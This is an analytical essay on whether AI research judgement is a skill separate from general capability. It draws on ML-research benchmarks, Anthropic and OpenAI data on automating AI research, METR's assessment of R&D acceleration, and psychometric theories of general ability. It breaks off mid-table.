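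Within each Huxley-Gödel Machine search, all versions of the agent use the same language model and differ only in their scaffolds, so the result doesn't show that general capability is a poor guide to self-improvement. To test that link, researchers could give models with a wide range of general scores the same starting scaffold, let each one rewrite it, and compare how much they improve. The programming tasks are also easier to score than research. Fixing a bug takes minutes and has a clear result, whereas one PostTrainBench task takes up to ten hours and its score can vary widely from run to run.

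Meta-Train, which *TrainExplorer* includes for comparison, is the closest thing to such a search on PostTrainBench. It adapts Meta-Harness, a 2026 method for improving scaffolds automatically. Its agent repeatedly proposes programs for training the small model, tests them and studies the records of earlier attempts, but it doesn't revise its own scaffold. With GLM-5.2, Meta-Train scored 32.9%, only 1.2 points more than ordinary Claude Code. The larger gains of AutoTrainess and TrainExplorer came from scaffolds that researchers had designed.

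## Is research judgement a different skill from engineering?

AutoTrainess and TrainExplorer improved agents' results partly by giving them rules of good judgement, such as trying a small run before a large one or changing one thing at a time. Agents seem to need such rules more than they need help with programming. But this does not show that judgement is a separate skill, because judgement and programming could draw on the same ability and judgement could be harder. The best data so far suggest that one part of judgement, designing experiments and learning from them, is closely correlated with general capability. There is much less evidence about choosing which problems to work on.

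### Inventing a method instead of tuning one

Most tests of ML engineering reward any change that raises the score. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reward only new methods. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas, from language models to robotics and weather forecasting. In each task, the agent must improve one component, such as the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. It can edit only that component's code, and a cap on the number of weights stops it from raising the score with a bigger model. It sees the code of at least three strong human methods and cannot search the web.

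Lyu and colleagues test every method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. They combine the scores from different settings with a geometric mean, which penalises methods that work in only some. For example, scores of 50, 50 and 5 have an ordinary average of 35 but a geometric mean of 23.

Each agent could test its code up to three times per task before choosing a final version.

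| | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Best human methods | – | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

(The human average is below 50 because different human methods do best on different measures.)

Further tests raised all five models' scores by similar amounts, 6.7 to 8.4 points, so most of the difference between them was present in their first attempts. Opus 4.6 beat the best human methods in robotics and optimisation. But experts who read the agents' submissions found mostly new combinations of the supplied methods and few new ideas.

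Lyu and colleagues also compared this prompt, which asks the agent for a new method, with an engineering prompt, which asks it to optimise an existing one. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same with both, while the other models did better with the engineering prompt. Lyu and colleagues conclude that weaker models are better at tuning than at inventing. However, GPT-5.4 was one of those other models, and it scores slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If general capability alone decided how well a model invents methods, GPT-5.4 should have done about as well as Opus 4.6.

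### Two research tests, one order

PostTrainBench puts the three leading models in the same order as MLS-Bench: Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4. A general index does not capture this agreement, as we would expect if research skill were a factor separable from general capability.

Three models are too few to establish such a factor, though, because two unrelated tests would rank them in the same order one time in six. The ECI difference between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 is also much smaller than the uncertainty in each score, so the index hardly conflicts with the research tests. On MLS-Bench, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are practically tied, with each ahead in six of the 12 areas.

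Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.4 is more solid, because Opus 4.6 did better in 11 of the 12 areas. But both benchmarks require a model to use tools over many steps, and Opus 4.6 may simply be better at that. To rule this out, testers would have to compare the two models on agentic tasks unrelated to research.

### More freedom to experiment

In a further experiment, Lyu and colleagues gave the agents more control over their experiments. In the ordinary version of five pre-training tasks, an agent can train a language model with 345 million weights three times. In the new version, it could divide the computing power for the first two runs among up to 20 smaller runs. The computing power a run uses is measured as the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. A model with 51 million weights, the smallest allowed, uses about 15% as much as the full model on the same text, so an agent could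 do 13 small runs with the computing power of two full ones.

Scores generally fell, although a good experimenter should benefit from this freedom. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget, while Opus 4.6 used a lot of its budget and did worse than before. Lyu and colleagues blame poor scientific judgement, including poor judgement about which small experiments would be informative. This is plausible, because a method that helps a small model may not help a larger one.

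The result is also hard to explain by a single research skill, because the model that coped best with the extra freedom had been the worst of the leading three at inventing methods. But there were only five tasks, and a model that starts with a lower score has more room to improve.

### Questions without a metric

In MLS-Bench, people still choose the problem and decide what counts as success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left more of these decisions to the agent. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model has changed in character.

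Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

The agents completed all the engineering. They fixed problems with rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents, although people had to repair a bug in the scaffold. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The literature searches impressed the reviewers, who also noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

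Even so, the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The paper on personas relied on a few hand-picked traits and drew conclusions that its evidence did not support. In the other paper, the agent tried several ways of detecting changed data, and when they failed, it argued that no detector of that kind could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the papers very hard to read.

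The run records show where the agents' judgement failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, because its first quick test looked promising. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent restarted with a new approach, although each had more than half of its $3,000 budget left at the end.

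GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the second project in OpenAI's own scaffold and made similar mistakes, so the failures were not limited to one model or scaffold. It also managed its budget badly, but in a different way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions. No human researcher attempted either question in six days, so we cannot tell from the rejections how much better a person would have done under the same conditions.

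The larger problem for estimating a loading is that the study compares tasks rather than models. Opus 4.8 could run experiments but not write a publishable paper, which shows that the second task is harder, but not necessarily that it requires a separate skill. When Kirgis and colleagues switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning in earlier trials, its papers were worse. This suggests that research quality can improve with capability even before it is high enough to pass.

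A test that every model fails cannot show whether research judgement is a different skill from engineering either, because scores that are all zero cannot correlate with anything. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, mostly in physics, chemistry and computing. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who had proposed the topics.

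The agents did differ in how often their papers were free of invented or untraceable results. GPT-6 Astra's papers passed this check on 11 of the 15 topics, GPT-5.6 Sol's on six and Claude Opus 5.5's on four. The other six agents' papers never passed. Partial scores like these could be more useful than the overall verdict for estimating a loading.

### Predicting which experiment will work

Researchers often call judgement about what is worth trying "research taste". One way to measure it is to ask a model to predict which of several experiments will succeed, then compare its answer with the actual results. This test requires no programming, so it separates judgement from engineering fairly well.

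*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can predict, from descriptions of two research ideas, which will do better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that looked up relevant papers.

By 2026, models' predictions had become useful. When Foster and colleagues let an agent compare 15 candidate changes before running one, it matched in about 15 hours what it had previously achieved in 24. But they used only one model for these full runs, so the results don't show how this ability relates to general capability scores.

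*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models could predict the gains from various changes to the training of a small language model. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gains ranged from −0.36 for the worst model to 0.62 for the best. When the models also had records of earlier experiments on the same system, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.90, so even the worst model with records did better than the best model without them.

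Reasoning for longer helped much less than adding the records. Raising one model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas adding the records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89. Much of what looks like judgement may therefore be knowledge of what other people have already tried. If so, a laboratory could get better predictions from an ordinary model with good records than from a stronger model without them.

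However, records can mislead a model that applies them mechanically. In one case, Wang and colleagues compared predictions about a variant of Muon, a method of adjusting weights. A simple statistical program predicted an improvement because similar changes had usually helped other systems, but the language model correctly predicted that the change would do harm. The system already used Muon, so it had less to gain from a variant than systems that did not.

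There is also some evidence that developers can train this kind of judgement separately. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained specifically to compare research ideas matched or beat frontier models, so the task does not require high general capability. But the comparisons came from public leaderboards for language tasks, and the paper does not show that the small models' choices would help anyone do research.

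Other tests measure how often a model agrees with human researchers. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals in which experienced researchers strongly preferred one proposal to the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences. Claude Fable 5 did best among the models, agreeing with 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, even though they were among the best models on general agentic benchmarks.

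The test is too small to show that research judgement diverges from general capability, though the results look that way. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points, so even Fable 5's score could be due to chance. If all the models are near chance, their ranking is mostly noise.

Agreement with people is also an imperfect measure of judgement. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write research proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas that researchers went on to pursue, but this measure would count a good proposal that nobody else had thought of as a failure.

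### Experimental judgement and the general index

The best evidence on how judgement relates to general capability comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). In each of its eight tasks, the model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, and a second agent does all the programming. The second agent always runs on Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill should have little effect on the scores. One sample task, which is not part of the test itself, is to choose the best training text for a small model from a large, messy collection in nine languages.

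Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, and recruited 24 human experts to work with the same programming agent. Everyone had 40 hours of computing time on one processor. The best expert on each task serves as the reference:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

A model's multiplier is the time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. A model that takes 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour score has a multiplier of 2, and one that takes 40 hours to match the expert's ten-hour score has a multiplier of 0.25. When a model is far from the expert's level, Jaffe and Sherburn compare it with other models and convert the result. GPT-4 has a multiplier of 0.03 and Opus 5.5 has one of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

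The multiplier is strongly correlated with the ECI but not proportional to it. Two straight lines, one for models before GPT-5.2 and one for models since, account for 95% of the variation in the multiplier's logarithm. The multiplier doubles every 15.7 ECI points for the earlier models and every 4.6 points for the later ones, so a forecast based only on the earlier models would have badly underestimated the later ones.

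Some of this close fit is due to the choice of models. The models span more than three years, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not adjust for release date. They also fit their trends only to models that were at the frontier at release, which leaves out GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5. Models behind the frontier are the most likely to show whether judgement can be better or worse than general capability would predict.

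The sudden acceleration may also partly reflect how the multiplier works. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of her final score in 20 hours and spends another 20 hours on the last 5%. A model that finishes at 95% has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that finishes at 100% has a multiplier of 1, so a small improvement in the result doubles the multiplier. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final scores, they found no acceleration.

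Designing experiments for a given problem is only part of judgement. TasteVal gives models the problem and a reliable score for checking their progress. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that score and the formula behind it. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Both fell by roughly the same factor, and the stronger model stayed well ahead. With only four tasks, though, the drops could be due to chance.

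*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tests the choice of what to investigate more directly. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed cheap follow-up experiments, which separate agents then carried out. Three AI models judged the results. On average, about three in five proposals from the four larger models were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models.

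The same two agents carried out all the experiments, so programming skill does not explain this gap. Experiments proposed by the smaller GPT-6 Luna were sound as often as those proposed by GPT-6.1 Sol, but they gave informative evidence about the hypothesis about half as often (38% against 74%). More capable models therefore seem to propose better experiments, at least when the difference in capability is large. Among the four larger models, the ranking changed from paper to paper.

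The models were less successful at choosing among their own proposals. Kanke found no evidence that the experiment a model ranked first was better than the one it had written first. A model that can propose good experiments may not be able to recognise the best of them. These results depend on AI judges, two of which were among the six models tested.

### Coding and taste in forecasts

Some forecasts treat engineering and judgement separately. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has one quantity for coding and another for research taste in its AI Futures Model. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that in this model, once AI systems can do all the coding, the speed of further progress depends heavily on how quickly their research taste improves.

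Two different quantities can depend on the same factor. Children's height and shoe size, for example, both increase as children grow. In the AI Futures Model, research taste similarly rises with general capability. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, uses settings under which taste doubles about every 8 ECI points.

If Jaffe and Sherburn replace that figure with their own 4.6, the probability of a "taste-only singularity" rises from 51% to 88%. In this scenario, better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. The calculation assumes that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to design experiments. If the ability to choose problems improves more slowly, the probability would be lower.

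### A second skill or the hard end of one scale

Agents could be good engineers and poor judges of research even if one ability lies behind both. Imagine an engineering test with a difficulty of 145 and a judgement test with a difficulty of 165, both with a slope of 0.15. The curve that Epoch AI uses for its index then gives these scores:

| General capability | Engineering | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
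| 140 | 32% | 2% |
| 150 | 68% | 10% |
| 160 | 90% | 32% |
| 170 | 98% | 68% |

At 150, the model is competent at engineering but nearly always fails at judgement, even though a single number determines both scores. Between 160 and 170, judgement improves much faster than engineering, but someone who compared only models between 140 and 150 might conclude that progress in engineering does little for judgement.

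This reading fits most of the evidence. It explains why Opus 4.8 could complete all the engineering in a project and still produce a paper that reviewers rejected. It also fits the finding that experimental judgement rises steadily with the ECI. It fits GPT-5.4 less well, because that model did worse than Opus 4.6 at inventing methods despite an equal general score, but this comparison covers only one pair of models. The small models trained to compare research ideas show that developers can improve one kind of judgement separately. They don't show that existing general-purpose models differ much in this way.

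Testers should compare models with equal general capability to tell the two readings apart. If there is only one scale, such models should be about equally good at judgement, whatever their age, developer or engineering skill. If judgement is a second skill, some will do better than others on several judgement tests, and will do so again when the tests are repeated. A recent small model and an older large one with the same ECI would make a good pair, because their developers probably trained them in different ways.

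A full test of whether research judgement is a separate skill needs at least three kinds of judgement test, such as designing experiments, predicting results and proposing what to study, alongside engineering tests and unrelated agentic tasks. If the variation in scores that general capability doesn't explain correlates more strongly among the judgement tests than between them and the other tests, judgement is at least partly a separate skill.

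Prediction tests are the cheapest place to start, because someone has already run the experiments and testers can ask any number of models the same questions. TasteVal costs far more. A run with Opus 5.5 costs $282 on average, so six runs on each of the eight tasks would cost about $13,500.

The number of models matters as much as the choice of tests. A study of 20 models, as many as in TasteVal, would reliably detect a correlation between leftovers only if the correlation were about 0.6 or higher. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 models.

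## As general scores rise, does AI's share of real AI research rise with them?

As AI systems' general scores rise, they do more of the research at leading laboratories, but how much more depends heavily on the measure. At Anthropic, the share of AI research that Claude leads rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly six months of 2026. At OpenAI, on one reading of the company's data, the length of task that agents could reliably finish alone hardly changed between January and July. Both results are compatible with a steady rise in general capability.

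Epoch AI estimates that general scores have risen by about 14 points a year on its capabilities index (ECI) since late 2024. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. If five points still correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of tasks the best models can handle should grow seven- to tenfold each year.

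### What Claude leads, and how fast it makes code run

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's AI research by how much of the work Claude does. Claude "leads" work if people supervise only the general direction. Anthropic puts the share of work Claude led at under 1% in February 2026, and InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) gives 1% for March and 26% for August. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam, a sceptic about runaway self-improvement, points out that Claude collaborated on or led over 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

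The index counts work that has crossed a threshold, and steady progress can carry many tasks across it at about the same time, so the jump from 1% to 26% does not mean that Claude became 26 times better at research. If the difficulty of research tasks follows a bell curve and Claude can lead any task below its own level, progress adds few tasks while that level is far below the average task, but many near the middle of the curve. The same rate of progress would then raise the share from 26% to about 85% in the next six months. The share would level off sooner if most of the remaining work, such as choosing what to study, is much harder.

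Claude's share also depends on how much staff trust it. They may keep closely supervising a type of work for months after a model could have led it, then hand it all over at once. Anthropic's own models also did the rating, so a bias in how they judge Claude's contribution would affect the result.

A second Anthropic series avoids the problem of changing tasks by giving each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster. The speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents such results as evidence that AI is accelerating its own development.

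Improvements to code multiply one another, so the 17-fold rise in the speed-up does not imply a 17-fold rise in skill. A model that finds three changes, each making the code run 1.5 times as fast, gets a speed-up of 3.4x. One that finds ten gets 58x, which is 17 times the speed-up from about three times as many changes. The task also has a fixed metric and a quick way to check each attempt, so it measures engineering and very little research judgement.

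### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how often coding agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need to finish them, and an AI classifier judges the outcomes. Tasks with an uncertain outcome don't count.

Naam concluded from OpenAI's chart that agents completed 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes without help. He estimated that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that July's results were similar to the January-to-July average. In its text, OpenAI doesn't give a task length for 80% success, and it describes success rates as generally rising over those months.

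The two accounts may differ because OpenAI's success rate includes tasks in which a person stepped in, while Naam's horizon includes only unaided successes. People stepped in on over half of OpenAI's successful tasks of four to eight hours, so agents could have succeeded more often without becoming much more independent.

By November there was clearer evidence that AI was getting better at working without help. A second edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, reports that unaided success doubled between March and October on tasks of two to four hours and rose even faster on tasks of four to eight hours.

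These figures also show how much the choice of success rate matters. Suppose the two groups represent tasks of three and six hours, and the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles. Extending that trend to other lengths gives the horizons in the last two rows.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
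| Task length at 50% success (calculated) | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success (calculated) | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, not far below the three- to fourfold growth expected from the ECI's rise. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. So the same agents can seem to be keeping up with general progress or falling far behind it, depending on how reliable they have to be. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate the trend to tasks much shorter than those in either group.

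In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam later estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which is close to the calculated estimate. He finds that OpenAI's horizon grew between June and October, but much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools, which can lower success rates however good the model is. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

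Naam also calculates that the horizon implied by the ECI is 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI. Part of that gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might work up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would still leave the implied horizon about three times as long as the one at OpenAI. Benchmarks thus probably overstate how much research AI agents can do alone, even if they correctly show that the amount is growing.

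### Long chains and changing assignments

When every step of a task must succeed, a small improvement at each step can greatly increase the chance of finishing the task. An agent with a 93% chance of completing each of 20 steps finishes the whole task 23% of the time. With a 96% chance per step, it finishes 44% of the time, almost the same increase as OpenAI reports for tasks of two to four hours.

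OpenAI's figures rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which all steps are equally hard and independent. In that version, an agent that finishes 46% of three-hour tasks would finish 21% of six-hour tasks and 94% of 15-minute ones. The reported rate for the longer group is 35%, and Naam estimates 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes. Agents may recover from some mistakes on long tasks, or the tasks may vary so much that some long ones are easy and some short ones are hard.

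The results for different kinds of work support the second possibility. Agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. These differences could also create a false trend if researchers change which tasks they delegate. If monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks and writing this code made up the rest, the overall success rate would be 36%. If monitoring grew to half, the rate would rise to 52% with no improvement in the agents.

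Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that changes in how researchers delegate work may explain part of its reported gain. The September report described growth in both monitoring and technical help, but also researchers giving agents more complex work, which could hide real progress, including during the months when the 80% horizon seemed flat. Monthly success rates for each kind and length of task would help separate these effects. Changes in delegation cannot explain the rise on Anthropic's training-code task, because every model gets the same assignment.

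Agents have taken over much less of deciding what to research. High-level planning was a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August. According to Infobae, researchers working on pre-training credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for either model. A rise in the share of tasks that agents complete could therefore greatly overstate their share of decisions about what to research.

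### Faster work and faster progress

A larger share of the work need not speed up progress by as much. Suppose AI makes half of a project's work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The project as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) = 1.8

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes such a limit at Anthropic, where people struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that a large rise in code output can come with a much smaller rise in research speed, since people also try more poor ideas when code is easier to produce.

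In the system card, a safety document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, according to TheZvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of about 1.7x.

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies heavily on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included unreleased Anthropic models.

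METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The central estimate of AI's effect is less than a doubling, but the top of the interval is well above that. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Both findings can be true, because spending also pays for staff and experiments.

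The acceleration is much less certain for AI as a whole. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when it includes models from other laboratories. Naam suggests that Anthropic progressed faster partly because it was catching up with the leaders. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautions that AECI favours tasks that are easy to check and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

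Staff reports are a poor substitute for better measurements. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats such informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for problems including its sample size and framing.

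All these figures come from the laboratories' own records, and outsiders can check little of the evidence behind them. Even METR's assessment depends on data that Anthropic supplied, and in the public version Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was still free to disagree with the company, and wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions, arguing that the missing details could help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised that Anthropic would publish its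 own analysis within weeks.

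## Do the skills move together because of one ability or because developers train for both?

General capability and research skill have risen together, most clearly in ML engineering. One ability could explain both, or developers could be training each new model more heavily on every skill. The few experiments that train a model on one skill and then measure others suggest that developers can improve ML engineering without improving other skills much, though training on ordinary software work also seems to improve ML engineering.

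### The deep and the contingent explanation

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores, calls the two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. A developer can improve only that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the contingent case, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

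Past AI systems include examples of both narrow skill and general ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark correlations look the same whether skills move together because of one ability or because developers train for all of them. Suppose models differ in one ability with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each test adds its own unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 1 point. The ability accounts for four fifths of the variance in every test, and any two tests correlate at 0.8. Now suppose that no general ability exists and that each developer splits its training budget evenly among a dozen unrelated skills. If differences in budget produce a standard deviation of 2 points on every skill, and luck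 adds a separate standard deviation of 1 point on each, any two tests again correlate at 0.8. Factor analysis would give every test a loading of 0.89 in both cases.

Krakauer points to two more ways correlations could arise without a shared ability. Developers train their models on much the same text from the internet, and they tune them to the same well-known benchmarks. He borrows a distinction from psychology between psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of test scores, and psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes those scores. The factor studies of language models concern only psychometric *g*.

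### The component that picks out Claude

The two cases lead to different results when developers have different priorities. In the contingent case, a developer that concentrates on one skill should produce models that are unusually good at it and ordinary elsewhere. Burnham found a hint of this in the second component of Epoch's data, which captures the most variation between models after the general component is removed.

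| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | A factory-building game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual puzzles about physics | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

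A model scores high on this component if it does better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than its general capability predicts. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, are all from OpenAI. Burnham called the component "Claudiness". This pattern fits Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding and suggests that this emphasis did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

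He counts this as only slight evidence for the contingent case, partly because the component is barely larger than chance would produce. He thinks developers' spending on specialised training tasks, such as those for particular industries, might be stronger evidence. If one ability drove all the skills, developers would have less reason to buy such tasks. But they might buy them and still find that the training improves other skills.

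The component matters for AI research because research tasks are agentic. If developers can raise agentic skill separately, a model's research scores will depend partly on how much its developer prioritized long computer tasks. This might be why Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 on two research tests even though their general scores were nearly equal.

Burnham also proposes a test that doesn't require training a model. Someone could find a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for and check whether scores on it still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which skills are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

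### Overlapping elements and mutual help

Psychologists have argued about the same problem for over a century, and two of their explanations fall between Burnham's extremes.

Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, from 1916, holds that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small mental elements. None of the elements is general. In the simplest version, the elements vary independently and by equal amounts, and a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses:

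correlation = shared elements / √(elements in one test × elements in the other)

If a coding test uses 40 elements, a research test uses 60, and the two share 30, their correlation is 30 / √(40 × 60), or 0.61. If every test drew its elements at random from one large pool, the results would fit a single factor on average, and each test's loading on that factor would be the square root of the share of the pool it uses. A test that uses 60% of the pool would have a loading of 0.77, and one that uses 15% would have a loading of 0.39.

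Research uses many elements. An agent that trains a small model has to write code, do some mathematics, read documentation and keep working for hours after things break. Sampling theory therefore predicts a high loading for research even if there is no general ability or research ability. On this account, a high loading would reflect how many elements research uses.

The other explanation is mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. Abilities start out unrelated, but each helps the others grow. With only two abilities, they end up at these levels:

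coding = coding's own potential + *m* × research

research = research's own potential + *m* × coding

Here *m* is how strongly each ability helps the other. If the two potentials are uncorrelated and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 2*m* / (1 + *m*²). An *m* of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.8.

A language model's skills can help each other develop during training, much as a child's can while growing up. A model that writes sound code gets more of its experiments to run, so it has more results to learn from. A model that is good at designing experiments finds its own bugs faster. Mutualism, unlike sampling theory, therefore predicts that coding practice makes later research practice more productive.

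### Small models that practise machine learning

Deciding between these explanations requires changing one skill and seeing what happens to the other. Several groups have changed one of the two skills by training small models intensively on ML engineering.

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on 12 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. Training rewarded the model according to the results of the programs it wrote, and lasted one to three days per competition. On average, the small model then did 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model that had no such training and used a scaffold called AIDE. Training cut the small model's error score for predicting leaf species from 0.88 to 0.12, compared with 0.44 for Claude. Yang and colleagues report that the small model did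 best of all on eight competitions, but their published scores show this for only seven.

The comparison favours the small model. Yang and colleagues rewarded it using the competition's test score, which agents in MLE-bench normally don't see. They then used the same score to pick the best of its 128 final solutions, whereas Claude's agent had to pick its own best solution. They also chose competitions in which the untrained model could already produce a valid solution. Most importantly, they trained a fresh copy for every competition, so each copy practised the problem it was tested on. The result shows that a small model can get very good at one problem, and Yang and colleagues leave new problems to future work.

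Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, did test new problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate 10,000 records of another agent's work on nine machine-learning tasks, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They tested it on three of those tasks and ten it had never seen. The score is the average improvement over a starting program, and a range shows how results varied with the scaffold.

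| Model | Average improvement on 13 tasks |
|---|---|
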